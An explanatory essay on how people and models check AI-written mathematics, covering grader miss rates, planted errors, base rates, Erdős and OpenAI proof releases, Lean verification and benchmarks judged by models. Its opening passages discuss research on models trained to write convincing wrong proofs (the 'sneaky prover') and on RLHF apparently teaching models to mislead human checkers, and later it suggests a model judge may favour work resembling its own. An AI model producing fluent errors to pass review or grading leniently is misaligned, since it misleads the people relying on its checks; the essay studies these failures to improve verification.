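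These results haven't held up well as evidence that ordinary training makes fluent errors worse. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, ran it again and found no support for the original claims. People did accept the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues showed them, so the experiment still shows that some wrong answers fool people far more often than others, but it is poor evidence that normal RLHF produces such answers.

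### Why readers miss fluent errors

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, suggests that polished writing removes useful warnings. In a human-written proof, the author's difficulties often leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls this "natural friction" and says it shows readers where to slow down. A model can present routine and difficult steps as equally easy. Tao also notes that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most interesting part, as First Proof's referees also found.

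Tao's essay draws on experience, not an experiment, and his main concern is what readers learn from a proof. Kirchner and colleagues found that people judged clearer solutions more accurately, so clear writing doesn't by itself hide errors. But those were solutions to school problems, in which no step is much harder than the others. To test Tao's idea, a researcher could write two versions of the same wrong proof, one in an even tone and one that explains the hard steps at greater length and labels them as hard. If Tao is right, mathematicians should miss the error more often in the even-toned version.

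Readers may also look for errors in the wrong places because models don't make the same mistakes as people. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that mathematicians develop intuitions about which human-written papers to trust. Those intuitions may be wrong for a model's work. A person who correctly set up the painting problem would be unlikely to get 3.25 from a calculator, so a reader might not check that line.

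Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 basic mechanics questions 100 times. It answered 11 correctly every time and 3 incorrectly every time, and on 2 of those 3 it chose the same wrong answer in all 100 attempts. A student who had seen it solve the 11 would have had good reason to trust its next answer, and asking either of those 2 questions again wouldn't have exposed the error. The questions were screenshots, so the model may have misread some of the pictures.

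Training plausibly favours work that looks right, but this is harder to establish. Tao argues that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output. The sneaky prover shows that a developer can deliberately train a model to write convincing errors, but the best-known evidence that ordinary training has the same effect is now in doubt.

Selection could have a similar effect without any such training. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong proofs, 80 with an obvious flaw and 20 with a subtle one. If a program or an author discards 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second before anyone else sees them, that leaves 8 obviously flawed proofs and 18 subtly flawed ones. The next checker sees fewer errors, but nearly 70% of them are subtle, up from 20%. A team that improves its automatic checks should therefore expect its human graders to miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

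Time and effort also affect how often checkers miss errors. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists overtrust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains among the reasons learners miss them. A tired grader with forty proofs to read has similar problems.

### A procedure for graders

A grading team can measure its own miss rate by planting errors. Someone who won't be grading takes correct solutions, changes a step in each so that the argument fails, and confirms that the change can't be repaired in a line or two. The altered solutions go into the pile with the others and should match them in style, or graders will learn to recognise them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes having a model rewrite a reply so that it becomes wrong but stays fluent and keeps its style.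 A person should still check that the rewritten solution is wrong.

How often graders miss errors depends on the kind of error. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of a model's feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincingly worded wrong explanations. In eight cases, for example, the feedback confused an ordinal variable, whose values have an order, with a nominal one, whose values don't. Planting only sign errors and misprints would make the graders look better than they are. A better test also includes a missing case, a theorem used outside its conditions and a false lemma with a fluent explanation.

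Suppose the team plants 20 errors and the graders miss 6. The estimated miss rate is 30%, but with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The team can also use this estimate to work out roughly how many genuine errors remain. If the graders found 21 genuine errors while catching 70% of the planted ones, there were probably about 21/0.7 = 30 genuine errors, which leaves about 9 undetected. Given the uncertainty in the miss rate, the number undetected could be from about 3 to 25.

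Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested models, not people, on pairs of research designs that differed by one planted flaw, and treats the accuracies as optimistic. Real designs can have several interacting weaknesses, and the judge has no sound version to compare them with. The same is true of proofs, so a team should also plant some of a model's own wrong solutions that experts have already rejected.

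Planted errors also show how much a second checker helps. If each checker misses 30% of the errors independently, both will miss only 9%, or about 2 of the 20. If both miss the same 5, they probably have the same blind spots, and a third checker from another field may be more useful than one with a similar background.

Graders should know that the pile contains planted errors, but not where they are. If the team announces this for every pile and plants errors in most of them, graders are more likely to be equally careful with every pile. The organiser must remove the altered solutions afterwards and identify them to the graders, because Li and colleagues' results suggest that people can learn false information from an error they didn't notice. The graders also need some solutions known to be correct, so that the team can count false rejections.

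Recording what graders do, as well as their verdicts, helps explain why they miss errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes planting misinformation in a model's replies and logging in detail what users did next. A grading team can more simply have each grader list the steps they checked in full. A grader who misses a planted error in a listed step needs more help with the mathematics, while one who misses an error in an unlisted step needs more time or a better reading order.

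It is better for the grader to write down, before reading a solution, what a proof would have to establish and which part looks hardest, and then to read that part first. Qwen's solution to the problem about |a| + |b| + |c| assumes that 17 is the maximum without proving it. A grader who looks for that proof first finds the gap immediately, while one who reads from the top sees several correct calculations first and may be inclined to trust the rest.

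The grader should then test any unfamiliar lemma on small cases. Suppose a proof says that if a² divides b³, then a divides b, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This looks reasonable and is true for every a from 1 to 7. It fails for a = 8 and b = 4, because 64 divides 64 but 8 doesn't divide 4. A short program finds this counterexample at once, but a grader who tried only the first few values of a by hand would pass the lemma.

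*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, notes that failing to break a claim does not show that it is true. The grader still has to read the proof of a lemma that passes the tests. The tests should include awkward cases, such as zero, equal values or an empty set, because Wen and colleagues' checkers accepted many wrong programs after trying only simple inputs.

Before accepting a proof, the grader can write the strongest case against it, or have a model write one. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong. But a model can write a convincing objection to a correct proof, so the grader needs to check the objection as carefully as the proof.

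Citations need the same care, since a false citation can point to a real paper, as several did in First Proof. For each cited result that the proof relies on heavily, the grader should open the paper, find the theorem and check that its conditions hold where the proof uses it.

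## Checking mathematics when nobody knows the answer

Planting errors works because someone on the grading team knows where they are, but when a model answers an open question, nobody knows where any errors are. Graders have no answer key to compare with the last line and no reference solution or marking scheme to give a model judge. The reader may also have asked the question because they couldn't solve it themselves. Tao reports that websites such as the database of Erdős problems already hold dozens of AI-written proofs. He says no expert has yet offered to check a substantial number of them, and in several cases the submitters said they weren't qualified to do so.

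### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are right, and a reader passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The reader then passes 95 right solutions and 180 wrong ones, so only about 35% of the solutions that pass are right. The real false acceptance rate may be higher than 20%, since people accepted about half of the wrong answers in one of the experiments on human checkers.

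Now suppose the reader checks the same solutions with an answer key that cuts false acceptances to 1%. Only 9 wrong solutions pass, so 95 of the 104 accepted solutions, or 91%, are right.

If a is the share of solutions that are right, r the false rejection rate and f the false acceptance rate, the share of passed solutions that are right is

a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f).

| Solutions that are right | Passed solutions that are right, no key (f = 20%) | Passed solutions that are right, with a key (f = 1%) |
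| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 35% | 91% |
| 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 90% | 98% | 99.9% |

An answer key matters a great deal when the model is seldom right, as is usual with open problems, and little when the model is nearly always right.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. In the example, the odds that a solution is right are 1 to 9 before anyone reads it. A pass from the reader multiplies those odds by 95/20 = 4.75, and a pass with the key multiplies them by 95. Adding a second reader with the same error rates would raise the share of right solutions among those that pass every reader from 35% to 71%, and a third would raise it to 92%. Several weak checks can therefore replace a key, but only if they make their mistakes on different solutions.

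### Why a benchmark score doesn't supply the 10%

To use the formula, a reader needs to know how often the model is right on questions like theirs. A benchmark score gives that figure only for the benchmark's own problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but solved only 2 of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, or 3%. Putting the first figure into the formula, with the reader who has no key, suggests that more than 99% of passed solutions are right. The second gives 13%. (Astra also had to write its Erdős proofs in Lean, which accounts for some of the drop.)

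Even on open problems, how often a model produces results depends heavily on who chose the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model produced results on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems, about 9%, after OpenAI had announced a 45% rate from an earlier test.

Users tend to ask about the step they are stuck on, and they may ask again until an answer looks convincing, which favours fluent errors. The share of errors that are fluent also rises if the model abstains when it is stuck. Tao adds that most public evidence about AI mathematics has a reporting bias, because people announce successes but not failures or the number of attempts.

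A user can roughly estimate how often a model will be right on unanswered questions by first testing it on similar questions with known answers, as Bui-Thanh did with the students' constants. The estimate will usually be too high, because questions that people have already answered tend to be easier.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems is a rare case with published figures for both the machine's checks and the experts'. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running the agent Aletheia on 700 problems that the database listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier, a model that checks its drafts, and this verifier passed 212 candidate solutions. Experts then reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

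| Experts' verdict | Solutions |
| --- | --- |
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

So 63 of the 200, or 31.5%, were mathematically correct, which happens to be close to the 35% in the worked example. The experts read only solutions the verifier had passed, so the figures don't show how many correct ones it rejected.

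Only 6.5% answered the intended question, and most of those 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. The other 50 correct solutions solved the problem only as it was literally worded. A database entry may leave out a condition that any specialist would assume, and the problem can become trivial without it. A judge that checks only the logic will pass such a solution, and so will a careful human reader who doesn't know what Erdős had in mind.

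Jenne and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with newer conjectures. They drew 200 at random from recent papers and had OpenAI's models try to prove or refute each one, in up to three passes. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. One counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Some replies also suggested a change to the conjecture that would rule out the counterexample, and the revised version was probably what the conjecture's authors had meant.

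A fresh copy of the same model reviewed the 125 proposals and passed 84% of them. Jenne and colleagues did not have experts check the proposals, and the pass rate alone is weak evidence of how many were right. If the reviewer passes 95% of right proposals and 20% of wrong ones, a pass rate of 84% means about 85% were right. If it passes 80% of wrong ones instead of 20%, the same pass rate means only about 27% were right.

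### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its internal model on those 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%.

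About 156 of the results, or 42%, came with complete Lean proofs, which left more than 200 that people would have to read. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The first of those issues turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two others took from it. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted these three withdrawals and 14 other proofs that needed repairs. They consider that number of repairs normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

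The 17 faults are those that people found in four days, so 17 out of 722, or about 2%, is not the error rate. Readers presumably went first to the famous problems, and any faults in manuscripts that nobody has opened are not yet counted.

The three withdrawals also show how errors spread when results depend on each other. The release's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results in the release. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the full argument would have a 73% chance.

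In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He says he wouldn't rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He thinks the tool would be unusable even at 99.999% accuracy. That seems too strong, since mathematicians already build on a published literature that contains mistakes. But his argument is persuasive for long chains of results. If a theorem depends on 100 earlier ones, each independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%.

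### Checks that work without a key

The simplest check is to substitute the answer back into the problem. If a model gives −2 and 3 as the solutions of √(x + 6) = x, substitution shows that only 3 works. A proposed counterexample to a conjecture can often be checked the same way, and 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release ended in a counterexample. Substitution can show whether a given value is a solution, but it can't show that the list is complete. If the equation is 2ˣ = x² and the model answers 2 and 4, both pass, although there is a third solution near −0.767.

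A reader can check a formula or an inequality by testing special cases or random numbers. A slip in the algebra usually makes a formula wrong almost everywhere, so trying one or two awkward values will catch it. These tests can miss a claim that fails only in rare cases. For example, the function li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x. The estimate is too high for every x anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first such x is probably near 10³¹⁶.

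Models sometimes treat a check of finitely many cases as proof. In *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), judges often faulted submissions for extending such a check to an infinite family, or for leaving an exceptional case out of a classification. One problem in the benchmark concerns Linus Pauling's formula for estimating the entropy left in a system like ice. The task is to prove that the formula's error vanishes as each point in a network gets more neighbours, however large the network is. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks whose size stayed within a limit that depended on the number of neighbours. Astra found a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size, and four model judges accepted its proof.

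Deriving the result again by a different method is a stronger check, provided the second method doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Li and colleagues found submissions whose own checks contained the same mathematical error as the solution. For example, a model might count the divisors of 360 by multiplying the exponents in its prime factorization, 3, 2 and 1, and get 6. If it then wrote a program to check this using the same formula, the program would also print 6. A program that tested every number from 1 to 360 would print the correct count, 24. The second derivation should start from the original question, preferably in a fresh session without the first answer.

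Asking several models is much less work, but models tend to share errors, and this matters most on hard problems. Suppose two models each get the right answer half the time, and 60% of each model's wrong answers come from the same mistake while the rest are all different. Both models give the right answer on 25% of attempts and the same wrong answer on 9%, so when they agree, they are right 74% of the time.

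If each model is right only 20% of the time, both give the right answer on 4% of attempts and both make the tempting mistake on 23%. When the models agree, their answer is therefore right only 15% of the time, which is worse than either model alone. Agreement is good evidence on problems the models usually solve, but it can be misleading on the problems where a user most needs help.

### What Lean guarantees

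A proof in Lean removes nearly all doubt about the argument. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, so a false lemma fails the check however fluently it is presented. Epoch AI notes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects wrong proofs to get through very rarely.

The reader still has to confirm that the proof is complete. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, with a warning, and also lets an author add new axioms. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For a finished proof, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms.

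The reader has to study the theorem's statement and every definition it uses, because Lean can't check whether those express what the mathematician meant. The reader can skip the intermediate lemmas, because if the kernel accepts the whole proof, even a bizarre lemma can't make the final theorem false.

Mickus and Petkevičius give a simple example. For non-negative numbers a and b, the average (a + b)/2 is at least √(ab). Suppose a model is asked to prove this in Lean but assumes that a and b are both at least 1. The result is true and its proof passes, but it doesn't cover a = 1/2.

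Definitions can cause subtler trouble by making a theorem cover cases nobody meant to include. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and the square root of a negative number is 0. If a theorem states that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 and requires only that a + b isn't negative, it covers a = 10 and b = −1. Lean accepts this case because the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5, although √−10 isn't a real number.

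These discrepancies occur in serious projects too. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten formalisation tasks about multiplying whole numbers faster than was previously possible. The project's website marked five as proved. Three of those proofs, all based on OpenAI's constructions, established the full claim, while the other two covered only particular constants. In a separate session, an AI model wrote 21 theorems that Lean's kernel accepted, but none of them made progress towards the target.

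One manuscript in OpenAI's release is about two-dimensional complexes, which are shapes built from triangles, but its Lean version leaves out "two-dimensional". Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point this out in *LeanReviewBench*, and OpenAI also documents it. Leaving out a condition like this makes a claim such as "every two-dimensional complex has property P" stronger, but makes "some two-dimensional complex has property P" weaker.

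When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) later surveyed 38 of the release's groups of results. It labels 19 of them as having a Lean proof of the main result, but its review didn't include building or fully checking those proofs. A "Lean" label in a list may therefore mean only that somebody saw the Lean files.

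### Whether the statement says what was meant

Kevin Buzzard's group at Imperial College London has measured how often experts get formal statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from one of the field's leading journals. They chose mostly papers whose statements were easy to express with existing definitions. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months, then reviewed each one in depth.

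Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited every file. They found nothing significant in 32 of the papers. In 11, they found mistakes in the Lean version, so 22% of the statements were still wrong after expert review.

In the other seven, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound on a probability that is always positive, and the bound contains the factor log ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the bound is 0, so the theorem is false. Any specialist would understand that ℓ has to be at least 2, but in Lean the condition must be stated explicitly.

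The audit prompt encouraged the models to test special cases and to look for an easy proof or disproof of the statement, since either would suggest a mistake. This works well for finding statements that are accidentally false. A statement that is too weak is harder to catch, because it is true and a proof of it will pass. By 2 October, people had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. These proofs are strong evidence that the 40 statements are true and weaker evidence that they are faithful, but nobody had found another mistake in the set since its release.

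Statements of open problems are even riskier, because if a mistake makes a formal conjecture false, a model can refute it and appear to have settled the problem. Formal Conjectures, Google's collection of conjectures written in Lean, had 3,604 statements by October and had received 511 corrections to misformalised ones, about one for every seven statements.

Models can help check whether a formal statement expresses what it should, but they aren't reliable enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 projects, each with a description of its intended meaning, and had six models judge whether the two matched. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, while calling every statement a mismatch would have been right 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra produced the first version of the labels, and a person settled the cases it was unsure about. The labels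 may therefore contain some of Astra's mistakes, and another OpenAI model such as Sol may share them.

People still have to check the meaning of some of the items a theorem depends on, but this is far less work than reading the proof. In one project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 items, and a sorting tool picked out 14 that a person needs to check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

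The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed. It states that all the zeros except −2, −4, −6 and so on have real part 1/2. By 2021 computers had confirmed this for the first twelve trillion or so of these zeros, but mathematicians still regarded the hypothesis as unproved.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to finish it. The Lean community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

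That was possible because computers checked the 17 million lines and people only had to check the statement those lines proved. The hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained both the zeta function and a formal version of the hypothesis. In that version, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean assigns the zeta function a value there, although mathematically it has none. Many mathematicians had used these definitions for other purposes, so someone would probably have noticed an error in them.

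OpenAI's October release had included a weaker theorem with the same advantage. It showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

Few problems are this convenient. A theorem in symplectic geometry may be impossible to state because Mathlib lacks the basic definitions. Browning and colleagues rated 30 of the 207 *Annals* papers they considered at the hardest of five levels, where writing the statement alone would be a major research project. Someone who writes hundreds of new definitions to state a theorem can make a mistake in any of them, so a certificate issued within a day would deserve much less trust.

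Even after the proof was certified, almost nobody could say why the hypothesis is true. Tao had warned in August that mathematicians might soon have a major result whose verified proof nobody understood well enough to explain. A shorter version of the proof, posted on 25 November, has 76,000 lines and would take the same reader about two weeks. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

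### Benchmarks of open problems

A test built on open problems needs one of these substitutes for an answer key. FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean, so it almost never accepts a wrong proof, provided the problems are stated correctly in Lean. Fifty of its 68 statements come from Formal Conjectures, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. Epoch AI says its staff aren't Lean experts and it is seeking further review.

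The drawback of using Lean is false rejection. A model that finds a valid proof but can't write it in Lean within the budget gets the same zero as one that finds nothing. Astra's two successes took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247, not far below the $300 limit.

A score from a single attempt is also uncertain. In further runs with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra refuted one of the two problems in all six attempts, but proved two new ones in only one of three attempts each. It solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

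OpenProblemBench uses model judges instead, which lets it include problems that would be very hard to state in Lean. Its 82 problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from physics, come from the research literature. Li and colleagues favoured questions whose solutions have a few decisive steps that a judge can check. Seven models worked on each problem for up to 12 hours without internet access. Four other systems or copies of the same models then marked every submission as solved, partly solved or unsolved, with instructions not to fill in missing lemmas themselves.

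All four judges ranked Astra first, but their counts of its solved submissions differed. GPT-5.6 Sol counted 15, Kimi K3 counted 13, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max counted 9 each. Each of the two stricter judges therefore rejected at least six solutions that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted.

Of the four judges, GPT-5.6 Sol graded Astra most generously and the Chinese models least generously. It accepted one of GLM-5.3's submissions, while the other three judges each accepted five or six. It may favour work that resembles its own, or it may be the best of the four at telling good proofs from bad. A tester could quickly find out by checking the grades against reference solutions, but these problems have none.

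Because so few of these problems have solutions, even a fairly strict judge can inflate the score. Suppose Astra had solved five of the 82. A judge that passed 95% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones would report about nine. If it passed 13% of the wrong ones instead, it would report about 15. Five true solutions could therefore produce all four counts. Judges in AdvancedMathBench accepted far more than 13% of wrong proofs.

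Expert referees could narrow this down by reading only the submissions that a judge marked as solved, which were between 30 and 45 of the 574 for each judge. At the rate of First Proof's June meeting, refereeing 45 submissions would take about 70 working days of specialists' time.
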